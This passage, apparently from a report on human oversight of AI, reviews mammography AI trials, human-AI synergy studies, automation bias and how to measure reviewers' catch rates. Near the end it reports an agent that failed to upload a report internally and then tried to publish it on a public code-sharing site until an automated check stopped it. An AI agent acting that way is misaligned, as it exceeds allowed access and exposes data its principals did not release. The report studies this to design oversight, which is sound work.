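|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings, and screening found 29 percent more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. But none of the extra in situ cancers of the milk ducts were low-grade, the kind most likely to be harmless. Sensitivity also rose when only invasive cancers were counted.

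The result for interval cancers is less clear. The researchers designed the trial to check that AI support did not raise the rate of these cancers by more than 20 percent. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI support, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. MASAI supports the claim that this arrangement is not much worse than double reading on this measure, but does not establish that it prevents interval cancers.

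An earlier safety analysis covered the first 80,000 women. Researchers could have stopped the trial if detection in the AI group had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, but it was 6.1. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, also show how well the score sorted the scans:

| AI score | Scans | Cancers found | Radiologists per scan |
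|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | One |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | One |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | Two |

The trial did not test whether the AI could clear the scans scoring 1 to 7 by itself, because at least one radiologist read every scan. Radiologists also recalled some women because of symptoms they had reported, such as a lump, and software that reads only images would not have that information. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* gives some support for trying AI-only clearance with the very lowest scores. Of 1,254 cancers in that study, 26 had a score of 1, and radiologists had found only three of those at screening. The other 23 were interval cancers, so human reading had not caught them either.

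Lång and colleagues list arrangements that MASAI did not test, including automatic recall above a certain score and AI in place of one of the two readers. Automatic recall looks unpromising. The AI marked 655 scans as extra high risk, and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39 percent. Recalling the rest automatically would have brought back about 400 more women.

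The invented screening service replaces its second reader with AI, so MASAI is not direct evidence for this arrangement. Hernström and colleagues cite more relevant studies from Sweden and Hungary, in which one reader with AI found 4 to 5 percent more cancers than two readers without it. MASAI had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it cannot show whether radiologists with AI do better than the AI by itself. It also cannot separate the effect of sorting the scans from that of showing radiologists the AI's scores and marks.

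Other services may get different results. All the readings took place at one centre, with one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. The AI has also changed since the trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the trial version with a newer one. Of the cancers that screening had found, 87.1 percent scored 10 with the older version and 93.5 percent with the newer one. If a hospital installs the update and keeps the cut-off at 10, more of these cancers will go to two radiologists, but the number of healthy scans sent to two radiologists may also change. The hospital would need to check that number before deciding how many radiologists to employ.

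## Test whether people and AI do better together than apart

A test of whether people and AI do better together than apart needs three arms: the person alone, the AI alone, and both together. MASAI had no AI-only arm. All three arms should handle the same cases or randomly assigned ones, and researchers should score them the same way.

The three arms allow two comparisons. *Augmentation* means that people with AI do better than people alone. *Synergy* means that people with AI do better than the better of the two working alone. An arrangement can achieve the first without the second. Suppose a radiologist and an AI separately give a yes-or-no judgement on the same 100 scans:

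| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Radiologist wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The radiologist then judges the scans again while seeing the AI's answers. Their original answers differ on 20 scans. The radiologist switches to the AI's answer on 8 of the 15 scans where the AI is right, and on 2 of the 5 where it is wrong. The final score is 86, made up of the 75 scans both originally got right, the 8 correct switches, and the 3 scans where the radiologist kept a correct answer. This is augmentation, because the score is six higher than the radiologist's alone, but not synergy, because it is four lower than the AI's alone.

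Always following the AI would settle 15 of the 20 disagreements correctly. The radiologist therefore has to get at least 16 right to beat the AI, and this one got 11. Even perfect judgement about whom to trust would score only 95, because the radiologist and the AI were both wrong on the other five scans.

The right comparison depends on the options available. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) points out that augmentation is a sensible measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. If a radiologist must decide every case, the hospital should compare the radiologist's score of 86 with AI to the score of 80 without it. If the hospital is free to choose, it should also know that the AI alone gets four more cases right in every hundred than the radiologist working with it.

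### What the experiments find on average

The 2024 review pooled 106 three-arm experiments from studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the AI systems were not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to search for, screen and read papers and extract the numbers. The agents started with 15,495 records and kept 420 papers, which gave 1,955 effect sizes, each comparing two arms on one measure.

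Both reviews use Hedges' *g*, which lets researchers combine results from tests scored in different units. They subtract one arm's average score from the other's and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. They then shrink the result slightly, because small samples exaggerate it. If people alone average 70 points with a standard deviation of 10, a *g* of 0.5 means that people with AI average about 75.

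| | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Together, compared with people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Together, compared with the better party | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

The brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals. In both reviews, AI helped people on average, but the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. The reviews have few studies in common, which makes their agreement more convincing.

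The newer result for synergy rests on only 54 of the 451 experiments, because the others didn't test the AI alone, and those 54 may differ from the rest. Removing eight outlying experiments shrank the shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20. The augmentation figure may be too high, since smaller experiments reported larger gains. Results also varied too much between experiments for either average to predict what will happen in a particular hospital.

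The automated method could add errors. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves. A second AI model, from a different developer, agreed with 90 percent of the screening decisions and 83 percent of the decisions on full papers. It found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers it checked. But the two models could have made the same mistakes. The review also covers only peer-reviewed work in English, so it lags behind the newest AI systems.

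The averages hide a split that the 2024 review found. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both, with a *g* of 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair fell short of it, with a *g* of −0.54. One experiment, by Cabrera and colleagues, used the same design for different tasks and shows both patterns:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
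| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 review, the person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. People who are barely better than guessing at spotting fake reviews have little basis for overruling an AI that is right 73 percent of the time. If this explanation is correct, synergy will get harder to achieve as AI overtakes people at more tasks.

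Dividing the work might help. In the newer review, both augmentation and synergy were greater when people and AI handled different sub-tasks (*p* = 0.005 and *p* = 0.031). This is only an association, because the review compared experiments that had not been randomly assigned to divide the work. The experiments that divided it may also have had easier tasks or more skilled participants. The review also tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, which makes chance findings more likely. The 2024 review included only three experiments that assigned sub-tasks in advance, too few to settle the question. A deployer has good reason to test a divided arrangement, but not to assume that it will perform better.

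The experiments may also underestimate what people could learn to do. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants were told the correct answers. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Where participants saw the AI's explanations but never the correct answers, synergy was clearly negative (*g* = −0.31). Where they saw both, synergy was positive (*g* = 0.30), but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. No study had varied the feedback experimentally, so this too is only an association.

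### Why shared errors limit the gain

A second opinion is most useful when it is wrong on different cases from the first. In the invented screening service, the AI misses 100 diseased scans a year. Suppose a radiologist reading alone finds 85 percent of all diseased scans. If the radiologist's errors were unrelated to the AI's, the radiologist would find 85 of those 100. But if faint tumours are hard for both, the radiologist might find only 40, while still finding 85 percent of all diseased scans.

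In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) worked out how much overlap a person can tolerate when they do not know how good the AI is. In their model, *θ* is the true value of some quantity, and *H* and *A* are the person's and the AI's predictions of it, each with some random error. The person can easily compare the two predictions but does not know how closely *A* follows the truth, so they consider a range of possibilities. Byun and Wilder ask when the person can use *A* so that the result is never worse than ignoring *A* anywhere in that range, and is sometimes better.

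The answer depends on covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high or low together. Let *δ* be the lowest covariance between the AI's prediction and the truth that the person considers possible. Let *γ* be the highest possible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's. For normally distributed errors, and with accuracy measured by average squared error, Byun and Wilder proved that a safe way of giving the AI's prediction positive weight exists exactly when

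*γ* < *δ* × Var(*H* | *θ*) / Var(*H*).

The fraction is the share of the variation in the person's predictions that is error. If it is 0.25 and *δ* is 0.4, the person can safely use the AI only if *γ* is below 0.1. If half the variation were error, the limit would rise to 0.2. A more accurate expert therefore needs an AI whose errors overlap less with their own. If the errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, *γ* is zero or negative, and any AI whose predictions are sure to track the truth to some degree will help.

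The condition guarantees an improvement over the person alone, so it concerns augmentation rather than synergy, which is a stricter test. The difficulty comes from the person's uncertainty about the AI as well as from overlap in their errors. Byun and Wilder show that a person who knew exactly how the AI's predictions related to the truth could benefit from any new information in them, even if the person and the AI shared many errors. Testing an AI on local cases is valuable partly because it narrows the possibilities the person has to guard against.

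Byun and Wilder compared human predictions with those of two language models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. On questions about future events, human and AI errors had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. On the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22. Some overlap is inevitable in forecasting because neither people nor models can predict unforeseeable events.

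The researchers also prompted the models to correct likely human mistakes or argue against the obvious answer. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task made the correlation negative. In that case, combining the predictions cut the squared error by about 6 percent compared with the best use of the human predictions alone. Newer models might do better, but a deployer cannot count on a prompt to produce an independent second opinion.

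### Radiologists who gained little from a better AI

People can also misjudge how much their own evidence overlaps with the AI's. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to judge chest X-rays. The radiologists saw the image alone, or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. Five experienced chest radiologists provided the reference answers, so "accuracy" here means agreement with experts.

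The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and an ideal combination of its predictions with the radiologists' would have scored 0.88. The clinical history, which the AI was not given, made the radiologists' estimates about 4 percent more accurate. Yet showing them the AI's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions helped when they gave disease a very low probability and hurt when they were uncertain.

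Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own. They also treated it as independent of their own, although both relied on the same image. A shadow that resembles pneumonia raises both the radiologist's suspicion and the AI's score, so a radiologist who takes the score as separate confirmation counts the shadow twice.

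The researchers then calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's score and a cost of $10 for a radiologist's reading. If a missed diagnosis cost less than $100, the AI should decide almost everything. At a high enough cost, people should be involved in 51 percent of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Few cases should go to a radiologist with AI help, because radiologists used that help badly and it did not save them time.

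The result for this policy, like the CoDoC results, was calculated from existing data rather than measured with the policy in use. The AI was an image classifier from 2019, and the researchers leave open whether the result holds for generative AI or after training. MASAI's higher cancer detection shows that it does not hold for every joint arrangement. Still, the result is a reason to question the practice of showing the AI's output to everyone on every case.

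A follow-up study of the same data, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026), suggests that less accurate radiologists gained more from AI, as did those whose confidence better matched their accuracy. It looked at yes-or-no judgements on 15 findings, such as fractures and fluid around the lungs. Average accuracy was 90.1 percent without AI and 90.6 percent with it, or about one more correct judgement in every 190. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which reports a separate experiment, also found that people gave AI advice too little weight.

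How radiologists respond to AI may change with experience. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12 percent by the second year. They might have learned when the AI was right, or they might have stopped checking. Patient mortality did not change, but it is too coarse a measure to show which happened.

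### What a contest between AI and doctors leaves open

Many prominent studies have only two of the three arms. In October 2026 Microsoft published results in *Science* for MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several AI agents to question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives these figures:

| | MAI-DxO | Generalist doctors |
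|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 22% without references, 36% with them |
| Emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

The article reports no result for doctors working with MAI-DxO, and the separate scores for doctors and the AI are not enough to calculate one. Suppose a doctor solves 36 percent of the hard cases and the AI solves 83 percent. Choosing the correct answer whenever either has it would score between 83 percent, if the AI solves every case the doctor does, and 100 percent, if the doctor solves every case the AI gets wrong. A doctor who sometimes overrules the AI wrongly could bring the result below 83 percent. To estimate the result more closely, a hospital would need to know how many of the AI's wrong cases the doctors got right, and then how doctors behave when they see the AI's reasoning.

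The human arm also has to resemble normal practice. Doctors in an early version of the study averaged only 20 percent, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) notes that they could not use search engines or consult colleagues. Access to references raised the score in the newer study from 22 to 36 percent. Even so, 박 relays TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams usually handle such difficult cases. The study shows that MAI-DxO far outperforms generalists on these simulations, but not by how much it would outperform a hospital's usual team.

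EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation also did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients. A three-arm design in that study would help hospitals decide how to use the system, although an AI-only arm might have to run in the background without affecting care.

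### What to measure locally

A deployer can run a modest version of the three-arm test before launch. The screening service could collect past scans with at least two years of follow-up. Without follow-up, cancers that every reader missed would count as healthy scans, which would hide shared errors. The service's own radiologists would read each scan with and without the AI, in random order. The two readings would be at least two weeks apart, the gap Agarwal and colleagues used to stop people relying on memory. The AI would also score every scan by itself.

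For each arm, the service should record missed disease, false alarms and reading time. If one arm misses less disease but raises more false alarms, the service can use the clinical director's figures for how serious each error is to decide which arm is better. The service should also fill in the two-by-two table of who was right when working alone, separately for diseased and healthy scans. That table gives the best score the pair could reach, and the joint arm shows how much of it they achieve. Results for each band of AI scores, and for groups such as women with dense breast tissue, can show where the person or the AI should work alone.

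The sample has to contain enough diseased scans. Suppose the service tests 200, and the joint arm finds 8 that the AI alone missed but misses 2 that the AI alone found. The joint arm's sensitivity is three percentage points higher, but two equally good arms would differ by at least this much about one time in nine by chance. With 800 diseased scans and the same proportions, the counts would be 32 and 8, and a difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The service sees 1,000 diseased scans a year, so its archive should hold enough.

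Radiologists who know that a test set is full of disease may look harder than usual, so the service should compare the results with those from live use. It should also tell radiologists how their cases turned out, and repeat the test after several months and whenever the AI changes. If the AI alone does better than the pair on low-scoring scans but worse on the rest, the service could add a fourth arm in which the AI clears the low-scoring scans and radiologists read the others.

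## Measure how many AI errors a human reviewer catches

A radiologist who checks the scans an AI has cleared is a safety barrier, and a service that relies on a barrier needs to know how often it works. The measure is the *catch rate*, the share of the AI's errors that a human reviewer detects and corrects. It gives a simple formula:

errors that get through = AI errors × (1 − catch rate).

In the invented screening service, the AI clears 94,150 scans a year, of which 100 show disease. If a radiologist reviews every cleared scan and catches 80 percent of the AI's misses, 20 patients a year still wrongly get an all-clear. If the radiologist catches only 30 percent, 70 do. The software, staffing and written procedure could be the same in both cases.

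Reviewers can also overturn correct clearances. The other 94,050 cleared scans are healthy, and a radiologist who overturned 1 percent of them would cause about 940 needless recalls a year. Even with a catch rate of 80 percent, that is roughly 12 needless recalls for each diseased patient found. A service should therefore report the share of correct clearances overturned along with the catch rate, since a reviewer who recalled everybody would have a perfect catch rate.

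Planners often have to assume how well reviewers will do. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI checks on payments in the United States food assistance programme. It assumes that staff correct 80 percent of the real payment errors the AI flags, and then tries 60 and 100 percent. In one design, staff review the flagged cases and carry out ordinary checks on others. When staff corrected only 60 percent of flagged errors, 24 jurisdictions met their target under this design, compared with 25 when the AI flagged fewer errors but staff still corrected 80 percent of them. A failed correction did more damage than a missed error because flagged cases got no further check, whereas ordinary review could still find an error the AI had missed. Trying several values is sensible, but a payments office would have to measure its own reviewers to know which one applied.

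### Why accuracy alone does not give the catch rate

Scans that the AI wrongly clears are often hard for people too, and a radiologist who reviews them knows the AI has cleared them. Both factors can make the catch rate much lower than the radiologist's usual accuracy.

A study of skin disease makes it possible to separate these two effects. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw the answer and sources of CORA, a language-model system that looks up medical texts, and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, so CORA helped them overall. The catch rate follows from the study's counts:

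| | Decisions | Share of CORA's errors |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was wrong | 92 | 100% |
| Physician was right before seeing CORA's answer | 48 | 52% |
| Physician was still right afterwards | 31 | 34% |

Before seeing CORA's answers, the physicians were right 71 percent of the time on all questions but only 52 percent of the time on the ones CORA got wrong, because those questions were harder. After they saw CORA's wrong answers, their accuracy on those questions fell to 34 percent because some physicians gave up a correct answer. None of the 44 who started out wrong switched to the right answer. Someone who used 71 percent as the catch rate would have expected about 27 errors to get through, but 61 did.

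The numbers are small and come from exam questions rather than patients. CORA also used Llama-4 Scout, which is much weaker than today's leading models. A better model would make fewer errors, but Chanda and colleagues warn that a system can raise average accuracy while making its remaining errors harder to catch.

Some studies understate how often AI errors mislead reviewers because they divide by all cases instead of only those where the AI was wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists were misled into adopting the AI's mistake in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2 percent. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so it misled pathologists in 10 percent of the cases where it could have. The equivalent figure for CORA is 18 percent (17 of 92). Neither figure gives the catch rate, because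 both leave out cases where the doctor would have been wrong anyway.

### Doctors who follow wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms after showing them suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which helped build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

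Training may not prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate an AI's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. One group got the original recommendations, and the other got recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

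The group with sound advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the flawed advice affected only the three cases that contained it, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from help that the group with flawed advice did not get, rather than from harm caused by the errors.

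### Explanations that persuade

Designers often add sources or reasons so that people can check the AI's answer, but in Chanda and colleagues' study these sometimes had the opposite effect. Physicians who started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when none of CORA's sources seemed to support its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. A passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof without settling the question. The researchers did not assign the sources at random, so the questions with persuasive sources may also have been harder.

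*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues with similar results. Biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

A larger experiment seems more encouraging. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some had no AI support, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. Step-by-step reasoning worked best, raising accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no support. The researchers conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify the model's errors, but their figures for wrong advice give that explanation little support:

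| Format of the advice | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 63–80% for the top diagnosis |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was also wrong. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (in 80 percent of cases, compared with 75 percent), which could account for some of the gain. A radiologist who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one, so the catch rate could be well below 70 percent. Radiologists were least likely to reject a wrong answer when it was at the top of a ranked list, even though the ranked list resembles normal medical practice.

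### Rare errors and wandering attention

Only about one in 940 of the cleared scans the radiologist reviews is diseased. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) cites an early experiment in which the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 percent as the share of images with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent.

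Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why. They distinguished *sensitivity*, here meaning how well people can tell targets from everything else, from the *criterion*, how much evidence people want before they report a target. Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity, but it made people demand much more evidence (*g* = −1.80). The shift was about the same for professionals and novices. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average may be too high. But most of the studies showed targets 2 to 5 percent of the time, still far more often than one in 940.

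If the criterion is the problem, teaching radiologists to recognise tumours better will not solve it. They would have to recall patients more readily, and some of the extra recalls would be unnecessary.

Adding reviewers can even make matters worse. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1 percent of them, and a majority vote of several students missed more. If three reviewers each have a probability *p* of catching an error, and they judge independently, a majority catches it with probability

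*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

The vote raises the catch rate from 80 to 90 percent when *p* is 0.8, but lowers it from 40 to 35 percent when *p* is 0.4. In the second case, letting any one of the three reviewers stop a case would raise the catch rate from 40 to 78 percent, but a false alarm from any of them would also stop a case.

Attention also fades. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. These results may not fully apply to hospitals. Kunar and colleagues cite research suggesting that the decline in vigilance seen in laboratories may not occur in real mammography, where the people reading the scans care about finding disease.

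The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable link between time limits and the size of the criterion shift. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, note that making people wait before they answer does not eliminate the extra misses either. Reviewers still need enough time to look at the case. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

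### What a reviewer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions for effective oversight that bring these problems together. The framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. To monitor an AI, overseers must have information that could reveal an error, notice that information and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill, willingness and an accurate picture of the situation, and they must coordinate with anyone who shares the job. The intervention must also be possible in the time available, and its drawbacks must be acceptable.

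For the radiologist who reviews cleared scans, the conditions might look like this:

| The reviewer must | In the screening service | A way it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Know enough | See the full image and the patient's history, and know which cancers the AI tends to miss | The screen shows only a list of patients marked "clear" |
| Be able to act | Have the skill and time to read the scan, and a quick way to recall the patient | The reviewer has five seconds per scan |
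| Have authority | Overturn the AI without asking permission | A manager must approve every recall |
| Be motivated | Get credit for correct recalls | The manager sets a target for scans approved per hour |

The researchers give productivity targets of this kind as an example of incentives that undermine oversight. They also recommend oversight at more than one level. A radiologist can correct the AI's reading of a single scan, but someone who looks at results over several weeks is better placed to notice that the AI often misses cancers in dense breast tissue, and to have it retrained or restrict its use.

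The researchers turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, writing down the roles exposed a risk that each of two overseers would leave the job to the other. These trials tested whether the template was practical, not whether organisations that meet the conditions catch more errors, so a completed template cannot replace a measured catch rate.

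### Design choices that could raise the catch rate

Reviewers who record a judgement before seeing the AI's answer form an independent opinion, and the record can be used to measure how often they change it afterwards. They may still give way to the AI. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered first, yet they abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI support improved doctors' diagnoses whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. As a further safeguard, the screening service has another radiologist settle any disagreement, so the first reader cannot simply switch to the AI's view.

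**Independent information.** In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to two groups. Both could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

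The trial cannot show how much of the gain came from the traffic light and how much from the accuracy figure. The result may also be better than a hospital would get, because the researchers planted the errors. Other models can probably detect a planted error more easily than a mistake they would have made themselves, and if they do make the same mistake, a green light could make the doctor more confident in it.

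**Reviewing fewer scans can catch more errors.** Suppose the screening service reviews only the 10 percent of cleared scans with the highest AI scores, and this group contains 60 of the 100 diseased scans that the AI cleared. The radiologist then has 38 scans a day instead of 377, and a half-hour slot allows about 48 seconds for each. One in 157 of the reviewed scans shows disease. If the radiologist catches 80 percent of these, the service finds 48 of the 100 missed cases, compared with 30 if a hurried radiologist reviews every cleared scan and catches 30 percent.

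The narrower review could also be better value than a thorough review of every scan. The earlier examples assumed that a reading costs 20, a false alarm 100 and a missed cancer 5,000. At those costs, and with 1 percent of healthy scans overturned, the narrower review costs about 198,000 a year and prevents 240,000 of harm. A full review with an 80 percent catch rate prevents 400,000 of harm but costs nearly 2 million. But under the narrower review, nobody checks the 40 diseased scans with low scores.

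**Rewards for correct stops.** Kunar and colleagues cite two studies in which money helped. In one, people missed fewer rare targets when they earned rewards for correct answers and lost them for misses. The other attached high rewards to the rare targets. Kunar and colleagues tested other kinds of motivation on students searching mammograms. Emphasising the medical importance of the task reduced misses, but having students sign a pledge to do their best did not. Falsely telling students that they were missing about 40 percent of cancers and that most people missed 20 percent also reduced misses, but it increased false alarms and left their sensitivity unchanged.

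A bonus for every overturned scan could therefore backfire. Suppose it raised the catch rate in a full review from 30 to 60 percent, but also raised the share of healthy scans overturned from 1 to 3 percent. The service would find 30 more diseased patients and recall about 1,880 more healthy ones. At the same prices, the extra recalls would cost 188,000 and the extra detections would be worth 150,000, so a bonus should depend on whether the recall turned out to be right.

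The text of an alert can affect what people detect. *The message matters* reports that changing the recommendations a detection aid displays affects how many rare cancers people find.

### How to run an inserted-error test

Real misses are too rare, and are discovered too late, to show quickly whether reviewers are doing their job. Becker and colleagues describe how airports address this problem with Threat Image Projection, which adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a traveller's bag. Screeners who spot it learn immediately that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly performance falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

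The screening service could do something similar with old scans that its AI had cleared but that later proved to show disease. Software would attach each one to an invented patient record, mix it into the day's cleared scans and remove it before any letter went out. Reviewers would know that the service runs such tests, but not which scans are tests. An error would count as caught only if the reviewer overturned the clearance. The service would also record how many healthy scans each reviewer overturned.

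Inserting one scan per working day gives 250 a year. If the reviewers catch 200 of them, the estimated catch rate is 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 75 to 85 percent. Between 15 and 25 of the AI's 100 yearly misses would then get through. With only 50 inserted scans and the same catch rate, the interval would be 67 to 89 percent, and 11 to 33 misses would get through. Comparing individual reviewers would require even more inserted scans.

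### How the test can mislead

The test itself affects the catch rate it measures. With one inserted scan a day, reviewers meet disease about once in 270 scans instead of once in 940, which probably makes them more alert. Becker and colleagues asked students to search for rare letters on a screen. In one of their experiments, adding extra trials with known targets raised detection of the real targets from 68.7 to 74.4 percent. If the screening service ran a test for one month and then stopped, its real catch rate would probably fall below the measured one. Testing all year avoids this problem and may also help the reviewers.

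Epping and colleagues saw a related effect on a platform where people label medical images for pay or prizes. Abnormal cells made up 20 percent of the real images throughout. When the researchers raised their share of the test images from 20 to 50 percent, people missed fewer abnormal cells in the real images, and their misses and false alarms were more evenly balanced.

Inserted errors also have to resemble real ones. When Becker and colleagues inserted targets of only one type, students got better at finding that type but not the other. In a later experiment, eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the type they had seen most often. A screening service that inserted only obvious lumps would overestimate how many AI errors its radiologists catch, and could draw their attention away from the faint distortions that the AI is more likely to miss. Inserting the AI's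 own past misses helps, but the service can only use those that somebody eventually discovered.

Caruso and colleagues found that telling people the right answer after every trial made them more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because there was nearly always no target. Becker and colleagues recommend immediate feedback on the inserted cases, which reminds people that targets do occur.

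Later patient records can help check the test's result. If reviewers really catch 80 percent of the AI's 100 misses, about 20 patients from each year's screening should later turn out to have had disease that both the AI and the reviewer missed. If 50 patients do, the inserted scans were probably too easy, or the reviewers had learned to recognise them.

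## Set approval points for AI agents that take many steps

A radiologist who reviews a scan that an AI has cleared judges one result and can look at the same image the AI used. An AI agent may take hundreds of actions to finish one job, such as reading files, running commands and sending messages, with each action building on earlier ones. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents produce plans, commands and results faster than people can meaningfully review them. Even if each action has only a one in 1,000 chance of being a serious mistake, an agent that takes 200 actions a day will make at least one on about 18 percent of days.

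Harm can come from a series of steps that each look reasonable. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, gives an example from inside the company. An agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check blocked the attempt. Trying another route after an error is normal, and a reviewer would have to remember what the report contained to see the problem.

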